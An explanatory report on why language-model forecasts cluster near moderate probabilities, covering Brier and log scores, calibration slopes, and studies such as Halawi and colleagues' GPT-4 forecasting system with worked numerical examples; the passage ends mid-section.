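# Hedging of language model forecasts toward moderate probabilities

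## What hedging is and how probability forecasts are judged

A probability forecast assigns a number to a claim about the future, such as an 80% chance of rain tomorrow or a 3% chance that a government falls before the end of the year. Hedging here means reporting a probability closer to 50% than the forecaster's own evidence supports. Meteorologists have written about hedging since the 1960s. Artificial intelligence researchers took up the subject after they began asking language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make forecasts. They noticed that many answers were moderate and few were near 0% or 100%, even when the evidence looked close to decisive.

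A forecaster who says 60% may be suspected of hedging, but this is hard to prove, because 60% could be exactly right for someone who knows very little. Most of the terms used to distinguish hedging from a lack of knowledge are older than language models and come from weather forecasting, statistics and medicine.

### One question, two answers

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket publish their questions in a fixed form. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a question about whether Starship, SpaceX's large rocket, would lift off before 1 May 2023. According to the background note, SpaceX had received a launch licence on 14 April, a frozen valve had stopped an attempt on 17 April, and Elon Musk, the chief executive, had promised another try in a few days. Under the resolution criteria, set in advance, the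 answer would be Yes if the rocket left the launchpad intact and under its own power by the end of 30 April, and No otherwise. An explosion in the air afterwards would make no difference. Resolution is the platform's ruling on the outcome, and this question resolved Yes on 20 April.

Suppose two forecasters read that note on 17 April and have the same evidence. One answers 97% and the other 80%. Both are on the right side of 50%, so how much better is the 97% forecast?

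The two standard measures for judging probability forecasts are the Brier score and the log score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of Yes and o is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which is −ln(p) after a Yes and −ln(1 − p) after a No. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, a 2025 review, traces the Brier score to a 1950 paper and the log score to a 1952 paper. Lower is better on both, and a forecaster's record is their average score over many questions.

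| Forecast | Brier score if Yes | Brier score if No | Log score if Yes | Log score if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.0009 | 0.9409 | 0.030 | 3.507 |
| 80% | 0.0400 | 0.6400 | 0.223 | 1.609 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The forecaster who said 97% beat the one who said 80% by about 0.04 on the Brier score. If the valve had frozen again and the launch had slipped into May, she would have lost by about 0.30. Her 97% was a good forecast only if launches in this sort of position nearly always go ahead. A single launch can't establish that, because an event with an 80% chance also happens four times out of five.

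The Brier and log scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the log score has no upper limit. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, and their average stays infinite however well they forecast afterwards. The economist Reinhard Selten found this unacceptable because it implies that "wrongly describing something extremely improbable as having zero probability is an unforgivable sin" (quoted in Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*). The infinite penalty is a reason to avoid forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%, but not to stop at 80% when the forecaster believes the probability is higher.

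### Proper scoring rules

Both scores are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. A scoring rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) gives the example of a forecaster whose belief is 0.6. Reporting 0.6 gives an expected Brier score of 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24, while reporting 0.5 gives 0.25 and reporting 0.8 gives 0.28.

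In general, if a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports x, the expected Brier score is q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x². Its slope with respect to x is 2(x − q), which is zero only when the report is honest, meaning x equals q. The slope of the expected log score is (x − q) / (x(1 − x)), which is also zero only when x equals q.

Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. If a rule penalized forecasters by the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, someone who believed the probability was 0.6 would expect a penalty of 0.48 for forecasting 0.6 but only 0.40 for forecasting 1. The rule would therefore reward exaggeration. The percentage of correct calls depends only on which side of 50% each forecast falls, so it is proper but, as Dimitriadis and colleagues point out, not strictly proper. Answers of 97%, 80% and 51% on Starship each count as one correct call, so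 a model could hedge on every question without lowering its accuracy.

The meteorologists' definition of hedging grew out of this theory. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) say that a forecaster hedges whenever the stated probability differs from the forecaster's true belief. This covers exaggeration as well as caution. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) observes that, under the traditional definition, even a flat "it will rain" is a hedge if the forecaster is less than certain. Writers on language models use the word more narrowly, for shifts toward moderate probabilities. They also need a benchmark other than belief, because it's unclear what a language model believes, or whether "believes" is the right word. Anyone can read the news articles in the model's prompt, so the definition at the start of this report is based on evidence instead.

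A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to hedge for a forecaster who wants a good score, but it has no effect on one whose habits come from something other than trying to score well.

### Calibration and the calibration slope

It may take a few hundred questions to reveal a forecaster's habits. A forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the events she gives an 80% chance happen, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Analysts usually show this with a reliability diagram, which has the forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie along the diagonal. Analysts often sort forecasts into bins, such as 60% to 70%, to get enough events per point. Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that the diagram can change with the choice of bins, and propose a method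 that determines the bins from the data.

Here are two invented records. Forecasters A and B each gave the five probabilities on the left to 100 questions apiece.

| Forecast | Log odds of the forecast | A: events that happened, out of 100 | B: events that happened, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.39 | 6 | 36 |
| 40% | −0.41 | 31 | 60 |
| 50% | 0 | 50 | 69 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 69 | 77 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 94 | 90 |

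Forecaster A is underconfident. Events that she called likely happened more often than she said, and events that she called unlikely happened less often. On a reliability diagram her points form a line steeper than the diagonal, crossing it at 50%. Overconfidence is the reverse: the stated probabilities are more extreme than the frequencies, and the line is too flat. (B has another problem, which comes up below.)

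Statisticians measure the steepness in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale 50% is 0, 80% is 1.39, 97% is 3.48 and 99.9% is 6.91. The scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 67% and going from 80% to 97% are both moves of 17 percentage points, but the first is a change of 0.71 in log odds and the second 2.09. This fits the intuition that going from "probably" to "almost certainly" takes much more evidence than going from "no idea" to "probably".

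The calibration slope comes from a regression of outcomes on these log odds:

log odds of the event = a + b × log odds of the forecast

A calibrated forecaster has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, fits this equation to prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, and reads it as follows: with the intercept near zero, a slope above 1 means that prices huddle too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. Forecaster A's slope is close to 2. Where she says 80%, doubling the log odds from 1.39 to 2.77 gives 94%, which is what happened. (Applying such a multiplier to new forecasts is the remedy known as extremizing.)

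The calibration slope is convenient, but people rely on it too much. Stevens and Poppe (2020), in *Use and misuse of the calibration slope*, note that the paper usually cited as its origin discussed "spread", not calibration. Forecasts can have a slope of 1 and still be poorly calibrated, for instance if every forecast is too high by a similar amount. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), writing about medical risk models in *Calibration*, say that even a good slope and a good intercept together don't guarantee that the calibration curve's points lie on the diagonal. They cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it for a precise curve.

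Log odds also cause problems near probabilities of 0 and 1, where they grow without limit and tiny differences in a forecast can dominate the regression. Le therefore drops all prices below 5 cents or above 95 cents on contracts that pay a dollar. That's reasonable for markets, but in a study of hedging the same filter would remove much of the range where hedging should be most visible.

### Ignorance, shading and the status quo

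If the forecaster who said 80% about Starship had not read everything, and had missed the news of the launch licence, then 80%, or even 50%, might be a fair summary of what she knew. A more extreme forecast would only make her worse. Some textbook "hedging" is likewise an honest report of what the forecaster believes, not an attempt to game the score. According to a discussion of forecast verification on the site of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, forecasters who avoid extreme probabilities generally improve their scores because they are then free to state what they truly believe.

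Suppose instead that she reads the whole note, puts the chance at 97%, and reports 80% to be safe. This is hedging in the strict sense, because she reports a weaker belief than she holds. Giving both forecasters the same evidence was a way to isolate it. Masnadi-Shirazi (2013), in *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers*, argues from the axioms of probability that forecasters with the same information must give the same number, so if one says 97% and the other 80%, at least one has made a mistake. The argument doesn't show which one, and the 97% may be overconfident. Many philosophers of probability would also reject the premise, because they think reasonable people can start from different prior opinions. With language models, "the same evidence" is also hard to define, because two models given identical articles still bring different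 background knowledge from their training.

Status-quo bias, which means giving too low a probability to change, can also look like hedging. A launch is a change, so on the Starship question a forecaster with this bias would also give less than 97%, and nobody could distinguish her from a hedger. Their forecasts differ when change is unlikely. If the evidence supports a 3% chance that a long-serving president resigns this month, a hedger would raise it to 10% or 15%, while someone with status-quo bias would lower it, perhaps to 1%.

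If Yes always stands for a change, Forecaster B in the table shows what status-quo bias looks like over many questions. Events happened more often than B predicted at every probability level. The slope is almost exactly 1, and the error is all in the intercept, which is about 0.8. The regression can therefore distinguish B from A, but only if all the questions are framed the same way. If some questions ask whether things will stay as they are, B's forecasts will be too low on some questions and too high on others. The intercept then shrinks, and B may even look overconfident, because confident forecasts of "no change" fail too often.

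### Calibrated and still in the middle

Many forecasts between 30% and 70% don't prove hedging, because such forecasts can be calibrated. In an example from *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022), it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. A forecaster who says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0. A second forecaster who says 50% every day is also calibrated, because it rains on half of those days, but his Brier score is 0.25. Suppose a third forecaster says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. She separates wet days from dry ones perfectly, but her probabilities are too close to 50%, so she is underconfident and has a Brier score of 0.0625.

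Foster and Hart write the Brier score as the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast. The refinement score measures how much the outcomes vary among days with the same forecast. The forecaster who always says 50% has a calibration score of 0 and a refinement score of 0.25, while the one who alternates between 75% and 25% has scores of 0.0625 and 0.

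A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain isn't hedging if he hasn't spotted the pattern in the weather, because 50% reflects how little he knows. Masnadi-Shirazi points out that forecasters who have only air-pressure readings, for example, can do no better than give the frequency of rain at each reading, even when that frequency is moderate. A language model with little or outdated news about a question may be in the same position.

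But if he has spotted the pattern and says 50% anyway, he is hedging as much as possible, and his calibration is still perfect. So neither good calibration nor a large number of moderate forecasts shows whether a forecaster is hedging. Underconfidence, the pattern in A's record, is better evidence because it shows that the forecasts carried more information than the stated probabilities reflected. But the case is much stronger with an independent indication of what the evidence supported. This can come from the model's own written reasoning, or from a crowd forecast, the combined probability of the people or the market on a forecasting platform, if the crowd saw roughly the same news.

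### From pretraining to reasoning models

Whether language models hedge for reasons specific to them depends partly on how developers train them. A chat model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Pretraining minimizes the log score of those predictions, which is a proper scoring rule, but here it applies to words rather than events in the world. In instruction tuning, developers then train the model on requests paired with good answers, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training moves the chat model toward answers that rate highly. Safety training overlaps with these last two stages and teaches the model to avoid harmful, reckless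 or inappropriate answers, for example by declining dangerous requests. Instruction tuning, RLHF and safety training don't require anyone to check a stated probability against what later happened. A reasoning model is a chat model with additional training to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, often through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and programming. On a forecasting question, it can use that reasoning to set out arguments on both sides, recall how often similar events have happened, and revise its first number before giving a final one.

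## How the pattern was first documented in chat models

Halawi and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, gave an early and detailed account of hedging in chat models while testing whether language models could forecast as well as the crowds on forecasting platforms. They posted their results in February 2024 and published a revised version at the NeurIPS machine learning conference later that year. Their system came fairly close to the crowd overall but did worse than the crowd on questions that the crowd thought were nearly settled, and they suspected that hedging was the cause.

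### A forecasting system built from GPT-4

The group collected yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, Good Judgment Open, INFER, Polymarket and Manifold. After removing questions that were vague, were too personal or had too few forecasts, they had 5,516. They used 3,762 for training, 840 for choosing the system's settings (the validation set) and 914 for testing. Every test question opened in June 2023 or later, after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have read about the outcomes.

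Halawi and colleagues first tested 14 chat models without giving them any news. Most had Brier scores of about 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%, or worse. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4-1106-Preview, scored 0.208. Halawi and colleagues calculated that always forecasting 37%, the share of questions that resolved Yes, would have scored 0.234. Some models refused to forecast, so one prompt required a number and included an instruction to use the base rate, the usual frequency of such events, if the model couldn't answer. A model that follows this instruction may give a moderate answer without weighing any evidence.

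The full system added news. GPT-4 wrote search queries, partly by breaking the question into smaller ones, and the system sent them to two news services. It kept only articles published before the date of the simulated forecast. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, rated the articles for relevance and summarized the most relevant in up to 100 words each. The system passed on the top 15 summaries. It repeated this for up to five forecast dates per question, at increasing intervals. For a question open for 70 days, the dates would be roughly days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69.

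GPT-4 then worked through a fixed list of steps. It restated the question, listed reasons for No and for Yes, rated their strength, and gave a first probability. Next it considered whether that number was too confident or not confident enough, and gave a final one. Halawi and colleagues say they designed these steps to fix failures, including overconfidence, that they had seen in the models without news.

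They also trained a version of GPT-4 to forecast without the list of steps. They generated 73,632 answers to the training questions, kept the 13,253 that had beaten the crowd's Brier score, and trained on the most recent 6,000. To keep the model from becoming overconfident, they discarded any answer more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's and averaged the rest with the crowd's forecast. Keeping only answers that beat the crowd limited what the model could learn about nearly settled questions. If the crowd had said 2% and the event didn't happen, only an answer below 2% could beat it.

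For each final forecast, the system combined six numbers, three from ordinary GPT-4 with different prompts and three from the specially trained version. It used a form of trimmed mean, which halves the weight of the forecast furthest from the median and shares the difference among the other five. (Averaging can itself make forecasts more moderate.)

On the test set the system scored 0.179 and the crowd 0.149. The system was on the right side of 50% in 71.5% of cases, against 77.0% for the crowd. Its score was about two thirds of the way from that of the flat 37% forecast to the crowd's. News improved the score more than the special training did. Without the training the score was 0.186, and without either it was 0.206. Later models did better. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, Lu (2025) found that the best ones apparently beat the crowd on 464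 Metaculus questions. But in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger still ranked superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, ahead of GPT-4.5, the best model they tested.

### Where the system lost to the crowd

Halawi and colleagues went back to the validation questions to find out where the system was strong and weak. The system rarely gave low probabilities. It did better than the crowd when the crowd was unsure, but worse when the crowd was nearly certain. As questions approached resolution, its score improved more slowly than the crowd's. They attributed this to the system continuing to hedge as the evidence became decisive, and suggested that safety training caused the hedging.

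| Forecasts compared | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd between 30% and 70% | System 0.199, crowd 0.246 | System 0.238, crowd 0.240 |
| Crowd within 5 points of 0% or 100% | System worse by 0.04 | – |
| Three earliest dates | System better | System 0.186, crowd 0.162 |
| At least five relevant articles | System close to the crowd, and better with more articles | System 0.175, crowd 0.142 |

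Sorting questions by the crowd's forecast would make almost any less informed forecaster's record look like a hedger's, as this one does. When a calibrated crowd says 2%, a rival has very little room to do better, and someone who has missed part of the news will sensibly give a higher number. When the crowd says 50%, its Brier score is 0.25 whatever happens, so a rival who knows even slightly more should win. A calibrated crowd with forecasts spread evenly between 30% and 70% can expect a score of about 0.237. The crowd's 0.246 on the validation set therefore reflects hard questions rather than any serious error by the crowd.

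The slow improvement near resolution is also ambiguous. A system that hedges will fall behind as the news becomes clearer, but so will one whose searches miss the latest article or whose summaries leave out the important sentence.

If the crowd is calibrated and the system has no information that the crowd lacks, the system's expected Brier score is worse than the crowd's by the squared difference between their forecasts. An average gap of 0.04 could come from hedging by 20 points on every question, for example by forecasting 22% when the crowd forecast 2%. It could also come from occasional large errors, such as matching the crowd on nine questions out of ten and differing by 63 points on the tenth.

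Accuracy could help here, because large misses, unlike hedging, often lower it. For example, Halawi and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the system had "7% higher accuracy" on questions where the crowd was within 5 points of certainty, even though its Brier score was worse by 0.04.

If the crowd was calibrated, the 7% can't be how much more accurate the system was. A calibrated crowd within 5 points of certainty picks the right side at least 95% of the time, so the system could gain at most 5 points. A relative gain of 7% is also impossible, because it would raise 95% to more than 100%. Higher accuracy than the crowd's would have been very strong evidence of hedging, since a forecaster who picks the right side more often and still gets a worse Brier score must be losing through the probabilities she attaches to her picks.

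The crowd may have been badly calibrated on these questions, although the group found it well calibrated overall. Or the group may have been comparing the system's accuracy on these questions with its accuracy on others, in which case the figure has little to do with whether the system hedged more than the crowd. The sentence may also be a mistake, and it doesn't appear in the NeurIPS version. Without it, the 0.04 gap is compatible with hedging but could also come from a few large misses.

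### What survived on the test set

The advantage on uncertain questions fell from 0.047 on the validation set to 0.002 on the test set, less than the standard error of either score. The system's early lead disappeared too. On the three earliest dates it trailed the crowd by 0.024, slightly less than its overall deficit of 0.030. Having at least five articles didn't narrow the gap. The system beat the crowd when the crowd was unsure, the date was early and there were at least five articles, scoring 0.240 against the crowd's 0.247. But only 22% of the forecasts met all three conditions.

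Some shrinkage was likely, because the group had chosen the prompts, the number of articles and the averaging method by their results on the validation questions. Those questions resolved before June 2023, and GPT-4-1106-Preview's training data, which ran to April 2023, may also have included some of the answers. When Halawi and colleagues asked the model for the outcomes of training and validation questions and told it not to guess, it correctly answered 39% of the politics questions and 23% of the sport questions. Remembered outcomes would help most where the crowd had been unsure. They would also make forecasts more extreme, so they can't explain why the system gave so few low probabilities.

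The system still did worse than the crowd on questions where the crowd leaned clearly one way. The crowd's probability was between 30% and 70% for about half of the test forecasts, and the system roughly tied with it on those. Almost all of the overall deficit must therefore come from the other half, where a rough calculation from the published shares gives a score of about 0.12 for the system and about 0.05 for the crowd. Hedging would produce this pattern, but so would a lack of information.

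### How could it be calibrated and still hedge?

Halawi and colleagues describe their system as naturally well calibrated. They tried two standard corrections, binning and isotonic regression, and neither improved its performance. Binning replaces each forecast with how often similar past forecasts came true, and isotonic regression does much the same with a curve that never slopes downward. For a forecaster like A in the earlier example, whose 80% forecasts came true 94% of the time, either correction would move the forecasts away from 50% and lower the Brier score.

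The system's forecasts were somewhat underconfident. On the validation set, events with forecasts near 0% happened less often than predicted, and those with forecasts near 100% happened more often. Halawi and colleagues attributed most of the calibration error to this underconfidence. It's better evidence of hedging than the comparison with the crowd, because a forecaster who merely knows less can still be calibrated. But the error was small. A commenter on the forum LessWrong thought the pattern was clearer in the validation diagram than in the test diagram, and noted that neither had confidence intervals. The commenter also asked whether Halawi and colleagues had tried extremizing, and they said they hadn't.

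Another commenter asked in what sense the system is hedging if its forecasts are calibrated. Halawi and colleagues replied that the models avoid extreme values, such as those below 5%, even when the evidence supports them. They added that this needn't hurt calibration, because calibration depends only on the error within each group of similar forecasts.

Suppose the system forecasts 20% for each of 100 questions, when the evidence supports 1% for 50 of them and 39% for the other 50. About 20 of the 100 events will happen, so the forecasts will look well calibrated. But their expected Brier score is 0.160, which is worse than the 0.124 expected from forecasting 1% and 39%. A correction such as binning can't recover the difference, because it adjusts every 20% forecast in the same way. If the system's forecasts were like this, that would explain why the corrections didn't help.

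The example also shows a limit to the reply. The system hedges on the 50 questions that deserved 1%, but on the 50 that deserved 39%, its forecast of 20% is too far from 50%. If it had hedged on all 100, fewer than 20 events would have happened and the forecasts wouldn't be calibrated. So a calibrated system can hedge on particular questions, but unless its forecast is 50%, as in the earlier rain example, it must make up for this with errors in the other direction.

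That brings the argument close to the commenter's view. If the system can't distinguish the two kinds of question, 20% may be its best estimate given what it has understood, and the fault is in its reasoning. The commenter's example was one the group had used to illustrate hedging. The question was whether Kevin McCarthy, recently removed as speaker of the US House of Representatives, would resign from the House by 30 November 2023. The system made its last forecast using articles published that day, which reported that he had announced nothing. It gave a probability of 20%, compared with the crowd's 1%, and McCarthy didn't resign by the deadline.

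The commenter suspected that the system had not accounted for how little time was left, and its written reasoning supports this. The specially trained GPT-4's reasoning included two strong reasons for No, one of them the lack of any announcement, but it never mentioned that the deadline was the same day. It treated McCarthy's hints about leaving much as it might have with weeks to go.

But the reasoning also contains what looks like ordinary caution. After describing the probability as low, the model wrote that it "should not be excessively confident in either direction" because McCarthy himself had sounded uncertain. It added that there was no well-established base rate for such resignations. Neither remark would have mattered much to someone who had noticed the date. The answer is a hedge either way by the definition used here, since the decisive evidence was in the prompt. We can't tell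 from the transcript whether the model would have given a much lower probability if it had understood the deadline.

Halawi and colleagues agreed that the objection was good and warned against drawing strong conclusions from their hand-picked examples. Their other examples are mixed. The model gave a 95% chance that *Barbie* would take at least twice as much as *Oppenheimer* on its opening weekend, while the crowd gave 73%. The model had treated projections as actual box-office results, and *Barbie* did not take that much. The model gave a 20% chance that Reddit would change or delay its planned fees for software developers, while the crowd gave 40%. Reddit did neither, so the model's more extreme forecast was better.

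Halawi and colleagues are more careful about the cause in the NeurIPS version. They say the system "possibly" hedges because of safety training, and list this among the paper's limitations as a hypothesis for others to investigate.

### Early results that don't fit simple hedging

For *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (2023), Philipp Schoenegger and Peter Park entered GPT-4 in a three-month forecasting tournament on Metaculus. Its forecasts were less accurate than the human crowd's and not significantly better than assigning 50% to every question.

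GPT-4's score doesn't show that its answers were close to 50%, because an overconfident forecaster can earn the same score. Someone who always says either 10% or 90%, and is on the right side 70% of the time, has an average Brier score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as a constant 50% forecast. Schoenegger and Park considered whether GPT-4's forecasts were drawn to the middle of the scale, and their data didn't support the idea. Their study came out some months before the Berkeley preprint, so the first direct look for hedging seems to have found none. But GPT-4 had no news-retrieval system like the Berkeley one, and hedging in the face of decisive evidence is hard to detect in a model that hasn't seen the evidence.

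*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) combined the forecasts of twelve language models on 31 questions. According to *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024), the combined forecasts rivalled those of a human crowd. But the models leaned toward Yes, with an average forecast significantly above 50%, even though almost as many questions resolved No as Yes.

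The shortage of low forecasts in the Berkeley result could come from hedging or from a lean toward Yes, since either would turn a 5% chance into, say, 15%. The two differ when the evidence supports 95%, where hedging lowers the forecast and a lean toward Yes raises it. The validation diagram shows underconfidence at both ends, which favors hedging, because a lean toward Yes alone wouldn't explain why events with high forecasts happened more often than predicted.

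One way to check for a lean toward Yes is to ask each question twice, once in negated form. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, and a model with this lean will give a total above that. In the forum discussion, Halawi and colleagues said that their system's answers generally didn't add up to 100%, but they didn't say whether the totals were too high or too low.

In follow-up experiments to their main study, Pratt and colleagues found signs of the opposite lean, with models tending to call most events unlikely. The main study tested PaLM 2, a Google language model, on questions from a prediction market inside Google where more than 2,000 employees traded a virtual currency. They removed questions about Google's own business, which a model trained on public text could hardly be expected to answer. Because PaLM 2's pretraining had ended in July 2022, they set the forecast date at 1 August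 2022, which left 78 active questions in their validation set. Prompts based on the habits of successful human forecasters didn't consistently beat the human baseline.

This resembles status-quo bias more than hedging, but it doesn't rule out hedging, since "unlikely" could mean 20% for an event that should have been given 2%. The conditions were also quite different from those at Berkeley. PaLM 2 relied on what it had learned in training, without new articles, and most of the events in the Google market didn't happen. With so little information, a low forecast may be a sensible default.

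Pratt and colleagues were more concerned that this default would be mistaken for skill, because a model that answers No to every question scores well when most of the correct answers are No. They therefore introduced a weighted Brier score, which averages the score on events that happened with the score on events that didn't, giving the two groups equal weight regardless of size. If 20 out of 100 events happen and a model forecasts 20% for each, its ordinary Brier score is 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for a constant 50%. Its weighted score is (0.64 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.34, which is worse than the constant 50%, whose score is still 0.25.

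The weighted score exposes a model that has learned only to say No. But it would be a poor test for hedging, because it can reward a forecaster for moving toward 50% even when she has good reason to believe an event is unlikely.

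## What hedging costs under the Brier and log scores

Under the ordinary Brier and log scores, a forecaster who gives a probability closer to 50% than the evidence supports can expect a worse score. How much worse depends on the score used, how certain the event was, and how many near-certain questions are in the set.

### The expected cost of a wrong report

Write p for the probability that the evidence supports and q for the probability that the forecaster reports. In these letters, the expected Brier score given earlier is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which multiplies out to p − 2pq + q². Reporting p itself would give p − p². Subtracting one from the other leaves the expected cost of reporting q:

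Brier cost = (p − q)²

The same subtraction works for the log score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the expected log score of a report q as p·ln(q) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − q), in a version where higher is better. After a change of sign, so that lower is better, and after subtracting the score for reporting p, the result is:

log cost = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

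Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The expected Brier penalty for hedging depends only on the gap in percentage points between the reported probability and the one the evidence supports. Reporting 50% when the evidence supports 60% adds a penalty of 0.01, and so does reporting 89% when it supports 99%. Under the log score, the expected penalties for those two errors are 0.020 and 0.081, so the second is about four times as large as the first.

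### Shrinking every forecast

Suppose a forecaster reads the evidence perfectly but divides all her log odds by √3, or about 1.73, before she answers. She hedges slightly less than Forecaster A, whose log odds needed to be roughly doubled. The penalties below are the same for mirror-image probabilities, such as 1% and 99%.

| Evidence supports | She reports | Brier cost | Log cost | Log cost ÷ Brier cost |
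|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.002 | 0.004 | 2 |
| 80% | 69% | 0.012 | 0.031 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 78% | 0.014 | 0.050 | 3.5 |
| 95% | 85% | 0.011 | 0.054 | 5 |
| 99% | 93% | 0.003 | 0.039 | 12 |
| 99.9% | 98.2% | 0.0003 | 0.014 | 49 |

Log scores are larger than Brier scores, by a factor of about 2.8 for a constant 50% forecast. After adjusting for this difference in scale, the two scores penalize the forecaster about equally at 80%, but the log score is far harsher at 99%.

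The Brier penalty for hedging shrinks near certainty because the forecaster's report also approaches 100%, which brings it closer to her actual belief. The gap between them is 11 percentage points when she believes 80%, 5.6 at 99% and 1.7 at 99.9%. The penalty shrinks faster than the gap because it is the gap squared.

The log score involves no squaring. Suppose the evidence supports 99% and a hedging forecaster reports 93.4%. If the event happens, her score is worse than an honest forecaster's by ln(0.99/0.934), or 0.058, which is about the size of the gap between the two probabilities. In the 1% of cases where the event doesn't happen, her score is better by 1.88, because she gave failure a 6.6% chance and the honest forecaster gave it only 1%. That advantage averages 0.019 per question across all cases, so on balance her score is worse by 0.039 per question.

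An honest forecaster can expect a log score of 0.056 and a Brier score of 0.0099 on such questions. Hedging adds 0.039 to the expected log score, making it more than two thirds worse, and makes the expected Brier score just under a third worse. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) notes that the log score can be read as the utility of a bettor with logarithmic utility, who cares about percentage changes in wealth. On that reading, 0.039 is the growth that the bettor gives up on each question by betting on q instead of p. Over 100 independent questions, this compounds to a factor of about 47 in wealth.

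### Floors, ceilings and the mix of questions

Some forecasters hedge only their extreme forecasts, by refusing to go below a floor or above a ceiling. With a floor of 5% and a ceiling of 95%, a forecast of 80% stays the same, but forecasts of 99% and 99.9% both become 95%. The change from 99% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0016 and the expected log score by 0.025. The change from 99.9% worsens them by 0.0024 and 0.046. The expected Brier score can never worsen by more than 0.0025, the square of 0.05, even for an event that is certain.

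The overall score penalty from this habit depends on how often it affects a forecast. The next table compares the habit with dividing log odds by √3, on three invented sets of 100 questions. All figures are average penalties per question.

| Question set | Floor and ceiling: Brier | Floor and ceiling: log | Dividing by √3: Brier | Dividing by √3: log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 at 99.9%, 20 at 80% | 0.0019 | 0.037 | 0.0027 | 0.018 |
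| 80 at 99%, 20 at 80% | 0.0013 | 0.020 | 0.0049 | 0.037 |
| 20 at 99%, 80 at 80% | 0.0003 | 0.005 | 0.0103 | 0.032 |

With mostly uncertain questions, the floor and ceiling barely worsen the scores. With mostly 99.9% questions, they worsen the log score twice as much as dividing by √3 does, because the ceiling stays at 95% however strong the evidence becomes. The same hedging habit can also do more harm on one question set under the Brier score and on another under the log score. Dividing by √3 worsens the Brier score twice as much in the last row as in the middle one, but worsens the log score slightly less.

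So readers can learn little about hedging from an average score unless they know the mix of questions, which can depend on fairly arbitrary decisions. If a platform turns "Which of these ten candidates will win?" into ten yes-or-no questions, at least nine resolve No, and several may be nearly certain from the start. Halawi and colleagues included questions split this way.

Shading every forecast by about 20 points could explain the 0.04 gap where the crowd was nearly certain. The Brier penalty for shading that much is 16 times the largest penalty a 5% floor could produce. It also far exceeds the penalty for dividing the log odds by √3, which adds at most about 0.014 to the expected Brier score. A forecaster would have to divide the log odds by about three to turn a 98% that the evidence supports into 78%.

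### Insurance against misreading

All of this assumes that the forecaster has read the evidence correctly. Language models sometimes misread it, as with the system that overlooked the deadline in the McCarthy question. Similar errors occur in FutureEval, a series of Metaculus tournaments for bots that use language models to research and answer forecasting questions. One entrant quoted in *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers spring 2026* lost 90 points because the bot didn't assume that the event hadn't happened yet. In a May 2026 synthesis of its own analyses, Metaculus describes bots that mistook open questions for resolved ones and submitted near-certain forecasts.

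Suppose a system misreads a fraction e of its questions and can't tell which. When it has read a question correctly, the event happens with probability p. When it has misread the question, its p is worthless and the event happens with some other probability f, the fallback value. The overall chance of the event, given everything the system can know, is:

r = (1 − e)·p + e·f

Because both scores are proper, r is the best report under either. With e at 5% and f at 50%, a forecast of 99% should become 96.6%, and one of 80% should become 78.5%. The system should report at most 97.5%, even if its reading of the evidence implies certainty.

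Moderating a forecast to allow for misread questions is arguably not hedging. A record of misreading one question in twenty is part of the evidence, and a forecaster who takes it into account is reporting what she has reason to believe. But a system that has never measured its misreading rate, e, can only guess how much to moderate its forecasts.

The formula moves a forecast by the fraction e of its distance from f, so it justifies limiting how extreme forecasts get but barely changes moderate ones. Going from 99% to 95% is right if the system misreads about 8% of its questions, or only 4% if a misreading tends to reverse the answer. Going from 99% to 93%, as the √3 forecaster does, requires an e of about 11%. But the same e would lower an 80% forecast only to 77%, whereas the √3 forecaster reports 69%. Reporting 22% when the evidence seems to support 2% would require misreading about two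 questions in five.

Here is what a single miss costs at different levels of confidence.

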